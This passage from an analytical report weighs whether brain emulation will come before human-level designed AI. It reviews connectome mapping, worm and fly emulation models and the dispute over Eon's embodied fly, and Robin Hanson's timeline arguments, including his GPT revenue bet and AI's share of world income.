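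Mammalian brains are much harder to map. Correcting one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, because it is larger and has more branches. The largest dense mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have corrected only a small fraction of it. In the human sample of the same size, they had fully corrected 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons by 2025, spending over 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

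Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google Research, cuts human correction work by a factor of about 80. Even with that reduction, the estimate for a human brain would be nearly four billion hours, or about two million working years. Many experts expect software to take over almost all of this work soon. But to map a human connectome for a billion dollars, the cost of the whole process, including scanning, would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

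Between the worm map of 1986 and the fly map of 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years. At that pace, a complete map would reach the human brain's 86 billion neurons in the early 2100s. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two maps, and the current pace could be much faster because most of the growth came in the last few years.

### Working out what the neurons do

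Functionalization has moved more slowly. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. Researchers have to measure that in living animals or find a way to infer it from the cells' structure and proteins.

Research on the worm shows why it is risky to infer how neurons interact from their wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and filmed how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that would not be expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. A modeller who had only the connectome would have got these interactions wrong.

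Recordings of neural activity have also improved, with the best capturing about a hundred times as much as in 2008 by Zanichelli and colleagues' measure, which combines the number of neurons with how often they are sampled. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells and spikes. Electrodes detect spikes from relatively few cells, while the main optical method follows many more cells but is usually too slow to separate individual spikes.

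| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest share recorded at once | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in several individuals | About half | 136 neurons with a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; correction still under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, slowly | A few whole-brain models, with little biological detail |
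| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Most of the brain, but without separating every cell | Nearly the whole brain, simplified |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples in patients | Whole-brain scale, with guessed wiring |

Better software can't make up for missing measurements. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 time steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on the rate at which more data improved the best-scaling type of network. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of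 hardware and algorithms.

Full recordings of brain activity in mammals may remain impossible for a long time, because light doesn't penetrate far into a large brain and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

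### The worm model and the fly models

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is the most advanced attempt to simulate a worm's nervous system together with its body and surroundings. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in detail, including 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The model worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. Removing either the synapses or the electrical junctions between its neurons disrupted its brain activity and forward movement.

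Zhao and colleagues checked only five of their neuron models directly against electrical recordings. They adjusted the strengths of the synapses, which they hadn't measured, until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm therefore shows that a detailed model can reproduce one behaviour, but not that it does so for the same reasons a worm does, which Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation requires.

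Shiu and colleagues' 2024 fly model covers far more neurons in much less detail. They used about 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and treated each as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. They took the relative strengths of the connections from the map and used each neuron's predicted chemistry to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of all the synapses, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts.

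The fly brain model made 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and got 91% of them right. For example, it predicted which neurons a taste would activate and which ones the fly needed to respond. This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map carries a lot of information about function. But the model's neurons stay silent unless something stimulates them, and it leaves out the direct electrical junctions between neurons and most of the chemistry that makes a hungry fly behave differently from a full one.

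In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body. Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the earlier result from a brain model without a body, so it probably isn't a new measurement of the simulated fly's behavior.

Eon Systems' longer explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Every 15 milliseconds, a program passes signals from the virtual world to the brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. One pair steers, for example, and another neuron sets the walking speed. A real fly has more than a thousand such command neurons. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and separate controllers, already trained to imitate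 real flies, moved the legs. The simulated fly's vision had little effect on its behavior.

Barrientos reported in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* that all of the fly's 139,255 neurons were controlling a body that walked exactly like a real fly, and that this needed no AI training. Eon's description of the leg controllers contradicts the claim that no training was needed.

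In response to Eon, biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that connecting a random network to the body as Eon did might also produce a walking fly. He adds that nobody can tell whether Eon's model does better than that, because Eon hasn't published the specifics. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 model and now works at Eon, told the magazine it was fair to say that Eon's model wasn't a full copy of a fly.

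Brunton's result casts the most doubt on the walking, because the trained controllers could produce it with very little input from the brain. The feeding and grooming circuits are less affected, since Shiu and colleagues had tested them against real flies before anyone added a body. Eon's main achievement was to combine several published models into a working loop.

The dispute also shows how little the field agrees on validation. Zanichelli and colleagues say it has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. They want tests of behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of neural activity. These tests work best when the wiring map and the recordings come from the same animal. One collaboration has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned that fish's brain, though it was still correcting the wiring map when Schons described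 the project.

### Mouse and human models

No one has built a model of a whole mouse brain from a mouse's own wiring, because no map of that wiring exists. Researchers have modelled particular regions, including a column of visual cortex with about 50,000 neurons.

A team at Fudan University in China has nevertheless simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 it ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

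This test of computers provides almost no evidence about anyone's mind, but it suggests that Sandberg and Bostrom were too optimistic about hardware. They had extrapolated that a million-dollar machine could run a model of roughly this kind by 2019. In 2024, a machine that must have cost far more was still 120 times too slow, mainly because its processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

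### Why a frozen emulation cannot learn

Neither BAAIWorm nor Eon's fly can learn from experience the way the real animal does. Both are frozen emulations, meaning that their connection strengths don't change. They can simulate how a signal passes through the existing connections, but nothing that happens to them has a lasting effect.

In a living brain, some changes in synapse strength last less than a second. Others develop over minutes or hours and persist. Over days and weeks, neurons also form new synapses and lose old ones. Some models include only the briefest of these changes. According to the 2026 memo, a frozen human emulation would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not much longer. It might answer a question but couldn't form a lasting memory of it.

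Modellers have learning rules that reproduce particular laboratory experiments, but they don't know whether those rules hold during ordinary brain activity. To find out, they would need to watch individual synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail require dead tissue and can photograph each synapse only once. A laboratory could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine different neurons after different delays. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million between $5 billion and $10 billion, but nobody knows how many a human emulation would need.

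A roughly correct rule might not be good enough, because small chemical changes affect how people learn. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, impair the formation of memories, and sleep loss disrupts their storage. The memo therefore suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with altered learning, emotions and personality.

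This limit matters for the emulation-first forecast because most jobs require people to remember what they did yesterday. A language model's weights don't normally change while it works either, but its developers train it to use the text it is given, including notes on earlier work, and can retrain it to add something. A copied brain would depend on changes to its own synapses, which its operators couldn't make correctly without the missing rules for how synapses change.

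### When emulation might arrive

Schons estimates that a convincing emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish might take another three to eight years, and that a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions, provided that a brain with fewer than a million neurons is emulated first. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would delay it possibly to the late 2090s.

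Anders Sandberg's median date for brain emulation is 2064, according to AISafety.info. Hanson's "roughly a century", counted from 2016, gives about 2116. The two dates are about 50 years apart, but they hardly conflict if their error bars are as wide as Schons's.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, and treats copying one person's memories and character as a further, more speculative step. Hanson's ems, by contrast, are copies of particular people. A generic brain would lose much of the inherited detail that was supposed to give ems their advantage, and a frozen one couldn't learn new skills to replace it.

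Each of these dates supports the emulation-first forecast only if designed AI reaches human level later. Hanson's own timeline put the median for human-level AI at about 2150, so ems in 2116 would have been early enough. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If that's right, even Schons's optimistic date is probably too late.

### Could AI speed emulation up?

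Defenders of emulation could answer that AI will bring these dates forward. It has already transformed neuron tracing, and it could also help researchers design experiments and fit models. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps extraordinarily but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. The work has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many involve handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. Researchers may also find that they need hundreds of kinds of molecular information about each neuron instead of a few.

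The 2026 memo estimates how long emulation would take even with superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability. It assumes that such AI would make tracing and correction essentially free. What remains is mostly physical work:

- Functionalization would take three to twelve months, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take two to four months.
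- Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another two to four months.

These ranges add up to between seven and twenty months. According to the memo, the work could take about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is realistic. Rushing would be a serious risk because scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had missed an important protein couldn't scan the same brain again.

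The estimated delay could be too long or too short. Superintelligent AI might find a much faster way to scan, although the memo's author doubts it, and testing whether an emulation stays sane for years could take years. But if human-level designed AI does the research that makes emulation possible, the forecast that emulation will come first is wrong, however soon emulation follows.

AI below human level could in principle help emulation arrive first, but it would have to take decades off emulation research without bringing human-level designed AI forward by nearly as much, which seems unlikely. AI developers can run many of their experiments entirely on computers, while emulation researchers have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to be preserved. AI has helped emulation research most with tracing neurons. It can do much less about the missing measurements of how synapses change, because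 someone still has to make them. Emulation could also arrive first if designed AI stalled or governments halted it, but the reason would then be the delay rather than AI's help.

What AI assistance does support is a weaker forecast, that ems will follow soon after other human-level AI.

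## The argument that language models are one more passing boom

Emulation can come first only if designed AI stays below human level for at least several more decades. In his answer to Return, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't arrive in the next thirty years and said he would be happy to bet on it. He probably wrote this in 2021 or 2022, so the thirty years end in about 2052.

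He reasoned that AI researchers have produced impressive demonstrations in every decade since 1950, and many people have taken the latest ones to mean that human-level AI is close. In his view, people judge the remaining distance badly because their own minds feel simple to them, since introspection hides most of the complexity. He preferred to measure progress by the share of world income paid for AI's contributions. Far more is paid for human labor than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. He wrote that the time to worry about AI displacing people will come once that share is high.

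This defence is only that designed AI is a long way off. Unlike the claim that copying a mind is easier than designing one, it gives no reason to favour emulation itself.

### Demonstrations and booms

Hanson is cautious partly because he was once wrong himself. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls reading in the early 1980s about Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko and an AI revolution that was supposedly about to change the economy. He left graduate school for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research, where he learned that the forecasts had been far too early.

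He says in the interview that booms of interest and concern about AI have come roughly every thirty years, and lists the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s to 1990s and the 2010s. The gaps are less regular than that, but the pattern of excitement and disappointment is real. He thought the 2010s boom was near its end, or at least past its peak.

Hanson (2023) kept to this view after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote *AI risk, again* that March in response to people alarmed by language models. In a passage quoted by *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says that bursts of anxiety about automation have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, he says, new demonstrations led many people to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon take over all human labour.

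Hanson suggested in the podcast that if people have made the same sort of forecast five times and it has failed each time, the chance that it's right this time is perhaps no more than one in five. That would justify being "pretty sure" that the current boom won't end in human-level AI, but it wouldn't rule it out. A lower or higher estimate would require evidence about this boom in particular.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that the earlier bursts are irrelevant because AI becomes dangerous near a threshold of roughly human-level ability, after which its progress accelerates out of control. On this view, the modest effects of weaker systems are little evidence of what happens at the threshold. This explains how a long run of false alarms could come before a real one. But someone could have made the same argument in 1965, and it doesn't show that language models are near the threshold.

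Hanson gave another argument against a sudden arrival of human-level AI in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts. If human-level AI depended on a single discovery that would take two centuries on average to find, there would be about a half-percent chance of finding it in any given year, including the next one. But he argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements and only a few large ones. If researchers have spent decades getting halfway, they're very unlikely to cover the other half in five years. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was an unusually large step, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

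Hanson would judge the field's progress by asking people who had worked in it for a long time, because they can list the simplifying assumptions behind a demonstration. He said that experienced researchers had agreed pretty uniformly that they weren't close to human-level AI.

Researchers can also be too pessimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-written solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. So Hanson is right that people are bad at judging how far off advances in AI are, but that is a reason to be very uncertain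 about the date, not to expect a late one.

### Asking specialists how far they have come

Before Hanson relied on AI's income to estimate how far away human-level AI was, he asked specialists about their own subfields. He explained this method in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012, after attending a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and only 7.9% salient, which the researchers defined as relevant to the main event and worth saying. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem.

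He guessed that in twenty years his own area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met the same question. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that researchers couldn't pick out whichever areas had since done well.

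The calculation assumes a constant pace. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years, the whole journey takes 20/f years, and the time still to go is 20/f − 20:

- At 10%, the whole journey takes 200 years, with 180 to go.
- At 5%, it takes 400 years, with 380 to go.

Hanson concluded in the post that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers he collected. Applying his formula to some of them gives the dates below.

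| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
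| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | After 3990 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Already reached |

The answers vary enormously, so a forecast depends heavily on how someone combines them. Hanson used the middle of the range. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* took the median of his full sample of about fifteen people and got 372 years from 2020, which is also what Mitchell's answer implies.

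AI Impacts had asked machine learning researchers a similar question in a larger survey in 2016, and the median of the 107 answers it used was only 36 years from 2020. When AI Impacts wrote to Hanson about the difference, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Answers did turn out to vary a great deal with experience.

| Sample | People | Median years from 2020 | Date |
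|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's acquaintances | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The eight veterans give a date close to Hanson's 2150, though eight people are too few to settle much. Newer researchers may overrate recent progress, as Hanson would expect. But progress may also have sped up, in which case the veterans' averages include slow early decades that newer researchers never saw.

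A calculation that assumes a constant pace leaves out some evidence of a speed-up, including evidence from Hanson's own sample. Of the nine respondents who commented on the pace, the three from 2012 reported no acceleration, while the two from 2016 said that progress had accelerated in the previous five years. During those years neural networks were replacing older methods in much of AI. In the larger survey, 67% said that their subfield was accelerating.

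### Objections to the long estimate

Alexander complained in his 2016 review that Hanson had ignored published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, and had relied instead on informal conversations. Yet Hanson apparently hadn't asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready, and cited a few hopeful articles by futurists for that date.

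This is a serious problem for a forecast about which technology comes first, because such a forecast compares two dates. Hanson held designed AI to a demanding standard and emulation to a lenient one. Asking neuroscientists in 2016 what fraction of the way they had come towards a working human emulation could easily have produced a date centuries away too.

Other readers doubted the sample. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in a 2016 review of timeline research that the respondents were people Hanson "happened to ask". Grace (2015) suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that he might have asked researchers who worked in unusually slow subfields or were hard to impress.

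Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, but didn't answer the complaint about surveys. He called the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic and claimed less expertise on it than on what would happen if cheap ems came next. That's a reasonable defense of the book, which is mostly about the em economy, but it leaves the forecast that emulation will come first with little support.

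In the 2019 interview, Hanson explained why he distrusted the published surveys. Researchers give much earlier dates for computers being able to do nearly everything than for most people losing their jobs, by a factor of two or more. Hanson argued that the two dates should be close if computers could do everything more cheaply. He thinks that people reasoning about distant, abstract things trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. Asking researchers about the past twenty years in their own subfield keeps them closer to what they know.

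This is a good reason to ask about subfields, but the 2016 survey suggests that the wording of the question mattered less than Hanson thought. Researchers who gave a date directly had a median of 2056, and the answers about fractions of progress implied the same year. Other wordings in that survey produced less consistent dates, so Hanson was partly right about inconsistency. But his estimates of centuries seem to have come mainly from his choice of people to ask.

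In *AGI Timelines*, Peter McCluskey raised a different problem, this one with using the median subfield to judge overall progress. The median subfield, or even the slowest, is a reasonable guide if AI must master many separate tasks, such as vision and language. But some subfields are rival methods, and once one method succeeds, researchers can abandon the others, so their slow progress no longer matters. McCluskey's example was genetic algorithms, which neural networks were already making obsolete. He thought Hanson had used "subfield" to mean both tasks and methods.

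Language models did what McCluskey described, across tasks as well as methods. Translation, summarising and answering questions had been separate research problems with their own specialists, and a single kind of trained network took over all of them. The table's estimates for language were wrong by many decades. Its estimates for robotics may hold up better, but mental work doesn't require robotics.

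McCluskey also partly defended Hanson, agreeing that forecasters too often neglect the record of past progress. He said they should weigh it together with detailed arguments about the technology. He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of other AI, given his assumptions about ems.

Alexander's other objection was that AI research would speed up as the economy grew and spent more on it. Hanson answered in the book that extra funding usually brings a less than proportionate increase in progress. Alexander complained that Hanson had cited only a paper on public funding of agricultural research. McCluskey found that elsewhere in the book Hanson also cites a study of all research spending in thirty countries, so the claim has more support than Alexander realised. Even with diminishing returns, progress would speed up if spending multiplied quickly enough.

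The assumption that progress is linear is the weakest part of the calculation. Todd admits to a similar mistake in his own forecasts for AI tests. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a subfield had covered 5% of the distance by 2012, and the distance covered then doubled every twenty years. It would reach 100% after 4.3 doublings, or about 86 years, instead of 380. If it doubled every five years, it would reach 100% in less than 22 years, in 2034. The answers Hanson collected are consistent with all three estimates.

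Assuming a constant pace also ignores how much the inputs would have to grow. In the twenty years before Hanson's first survey, the computing power available to AI researchers increased roughly a thousandfold. If each further 5% of the distance needed another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress would take about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing power as researchers started with. It's much more plausible that the specialists were describing an early, slow period and that progress later speeds up.

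### The bet on GPT revenue

Hanson also bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025, a short-term prediction that makes his view of this boom easier to check. The terms come from the Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language*. When it closed, its 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. It isn't clear how much he staked, who took the other side, or whether they have settled.

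OpenAI's revenue leaves little doubt that he lost. A commenter on the forecasting-market question *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?* collected estimates of the company's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve). It was about $1.6 billion near the end of 2023 and $3.6 billion by August 2024. The company projected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024. Nearly all of its products ran on GPT models, so total revenue from those models must have passed $1 billion well before the deadline. By June 2025, OpenAI was reporting annualized revenue of $10 billion (Fortune, 2025).

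Losing this bet doesn't refute the 2150 estimate, because a product can earn many billions of dollars without ever threatening most people's jobs. A billion dollars is only about a thousandth of 1% of world output, and chewing gum makers take in far more.

But revenue was a measure Hanson himself favoured, and he chose the threshold. He had complained that people in past booms were impressed by demonstrations when they should have looked at what AI was earning, and the bet applied that test to language models. If this boom had resembled the earlier ones, GPT would have kept impressing people without attracting many customers. It attracted them quickly, so the bet is good evidence that this boom differs from the others in the way he considered most important. It should also lower confidence in his other judgements about how slowly AI's income will grow, including the one behind 2150.

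### AI's share of world income in 2026

Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion only by the end of the year. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the companies' share is

$100 billion ÷ $120 trillion ≈ 0.08%

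This rough version of Hanson's measure leaves out other AI companies and counts money that OpenAI and Anthropic pass on to chip makers and data centres. But a twofold error would change the result by only one doubling.

Workers receive very roughly half of the world's income, so half is a sensible threshold for a high AI share. The 0.08% would have to grow about six-hundredfold to reach it, which is a little more than nine doublings.

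| Time for AI's share to double | Years to reach half | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 | Early 2031 |
| 1 year | 9.2 | Late 2035 |
| 2.8 years | 26 | About 2052 |
| 13.4 years | 124 | About 2150 |

If AI's share doubled about every thirteen years from now on, it would not reach half until 2150. OpenAI's revenue doubled roughly every seven months between late 2023 and June 2025. Even at a fifth of that growth rate, AI's share would reach half by about 2052, when Hanson's thirty years end.

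The arithmetic also makes it risky to wait until the share is high before worrying. If the share doubled every year, it would still be below 3% in the summer of 2031, after five doublings, but would reach half a little over four years later. Hanson described the share as very low and rising very slowly. In 2026 it's still very low, but it's no longer rising very slowly, and his long timeline depended on that slow growth.

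None of this shows that the doublings will continue. A company can double its revenue from $1 billion by selling to more programmers and office workers, but to reach half of world income, AI companies would have to take in about $60 trillion a year. They would need customers in every large industry, including many where the work is physical or the law requires a person to do it. Competition could also push prices down, and AI might then do much more work while earning little more, so its share of income would understate what it can do. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, but says this may prove too optimistic.

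Revenue can also make a product look healthier than it is. Fortune reported that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. If investors are paying part of the cost of each answer, some customers will leave when prices rise to cover that part. A fall in investment could then produce the bust that Hanson's pattern predicts, although the models and most of what people had learned from building them would remain.

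### Slow adoption and ordinary growth

The wider economy supports Hanson's argument better than AI companies' revenue does. Todd reports no large effect of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. At the end of 2025, workers were using AI for only about 5.7% of work tasks, though that was more than the 4% that most forecasters had predicted.

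In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economic future, the economist Charles Jones (2026) explains this by comparing the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a project takes a hundred days and AI learns to do ninety days' worth of it instantly. The project still takes ten days, however much better AI gets at its part. Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. He expects the tasks that people still do to delay AI's effects by decades, although growth might exceed 5% a year once AI has automated nearly all of them. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

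In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they note would already be massive.

These arguments support Hanson's view that the economy will change slowly, at least for a while, but not his conclusion about human-level AI. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and expect economic growth to lag behind it. If they're right, AI could be capable of nearly all mental work years before its share of income became large. A low share would then be poor evidence that human-level AI is far away, and the emulation-first forecast would fail while economic statistics still looked fairly ordinary.

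Hanson disagrees about the lag. In his Return answer, he argued that most factories need only a few months to produce goods worth as much as the factory cost. The economy can't double that fast today because factories can't make people, who take decades to grow up. Once renting a human-level AI cost no more than hiring a person, factories could make everything they needed, and the whole economy could double every few months. On this view, if cheap human-level AI had arrived, it would be obvious to everyone from the growth figures.

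Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore some evidence that AI able to replace people cheaply across the whole economy, including factories, hasn't arrived. It is much weaker evidence about how soon such AI will arrive. Hanson's argument also requires machines that can do the physical work in factories. AI that could do every desk job but couldn't repair a machine would meet this report's definition of human-level AI without causing the growth he describes.

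### Whether Hanson has changed his dates

It is unclear whether Hanson revised the 2150 estimate in 2025 or 2026, or whether he still holds it. In the March 2023 post he wrote that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a much faster period of growth "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought the most likely cause was AI, perhaps as brain emulations or in more alien forms. He had evidently not shortened his timescale by much in response to ChatGPT. But most of the growth in AI revenue came after that post, so we can't infer from it how he would apply his own measure to the 2026 figures.

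## The argument that language models are less general than an emulated person

Someone who accepts that AI revenue is growing quickly can still doubt that language models will ever do everything a person does. A successful emulation would have all the abilities of the person copied at once, whereas a language model can be superb at one task and poor at a similar one. On this view, language models could improve for decades without becoming human-level AI, and emulation could still get there first.

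### What Hanson has said

Hanson comes closest to this argument in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about why some new technologies wipe out old ones while others only take a share. He says the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Asphalt carries most traffic because it beats gravel almost everywhere that people drive much. Steel replaced wood in many structures, but builders still use plenty of wood. Technologies that win outright tend to arrive all at once, from one or a few key innovations.

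Hanson calls ems "an all-or-nothing tech that quite closely substitutes for humans" and thinks they would displace most people within a short period. He expects other AI, which varies hugely in design, to become general only as the world economy slowly collects many specific tools and abilities.

The post doesn't mention language models. It is also about how quickly each technology would spread, and it even allows for computers taking many jobs from people before ems exist. As a defence of the emulation-first forecast against language models, the argument has to be reconstructed:

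1. A successful em can do whatever the copied person could do, from the start.
2. Other AI becomes general only by collecting many abilities over a long time.
3. Language models still lack some of those abilities.
4. Filling the gaps will take longer than finishing emulation.

Hanson states steps 1 and 2 himself. Steps 3 and 4 are a reconstruction from his premises, and the forecast depends on step 4.

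Hanson's other remarks fit the reconstruction but don't complete it. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that researchers in the 1960s expected a program that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they hadn't appreciated how many kinds of task and environment there are. He doubted that AI could yet handle all the small, messy problems that insects solve. He also discussed ems and language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode's notes list chess and routine benchmarks as poor predictors of how AI performs in the economy, but this is the programme's summary, not a quotation from him. Koene's view that the brain's algorithms work together is related, but it isn't a forecast about which technology will arrive first.

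### Three meanings of "general"

People who disagree about whether an AI is general often have different standards in mind. One is whether the system matches people across many kinds of task. Another is whether it can take on unfamiliar work and get better at it over weeks and months, as a new employee does. A third is whether an employer would be better off using the system in a person's place.

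A very narrow machine can replace workers. A commenter on Hanson's post gives the example of the cash machine, which has none of a bank clerk's social relationships. A system could also be broad and able to learn but too expensive to employ. An em that needed 10,000 H100 chips, the low end of the 2026 memo's estimate, would cost $10,000 an hour even at a dollar per chip-hour, which is more than almost any employer pays a person.

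A frozen emulation would fail differently. It might know everything the original person knew, but it couldn't learn a new colleague's name.

An em's breadth is also easy to overstate, because an em would have only one person's abilities. A copy of a tax accountant couldn't fly a plane or read Thai unless the accountant could. A language model already knows about more subjects than any one person. People are general mainly because they can learn many jobs, so the claim that ems would be more general than language models depends mostly on ems' ability to learn.

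| Standard | Language models, late 2026 | Frozen human emulation | Complete em on 10,000 or more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Near expert level on many computer tasks, with gaps | Perhaps, for tasks that take minutes | As broad as the person copied |
| Learning on the job | Quick in unfamiliar puzzles, weaker at picking up an employer's standards | No | Yes |
| Replacement | Some tasks and projects | No | Probably too expensive |

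These standards help explain why informed people describe the newest models so differently. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman was saying artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He pointed out that this definition excludes most actual jobs, because computer work is only part of them. Even within the definition, he found important areas where the model fell well behind people.

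### Where the models fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders scored the results against the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

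The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

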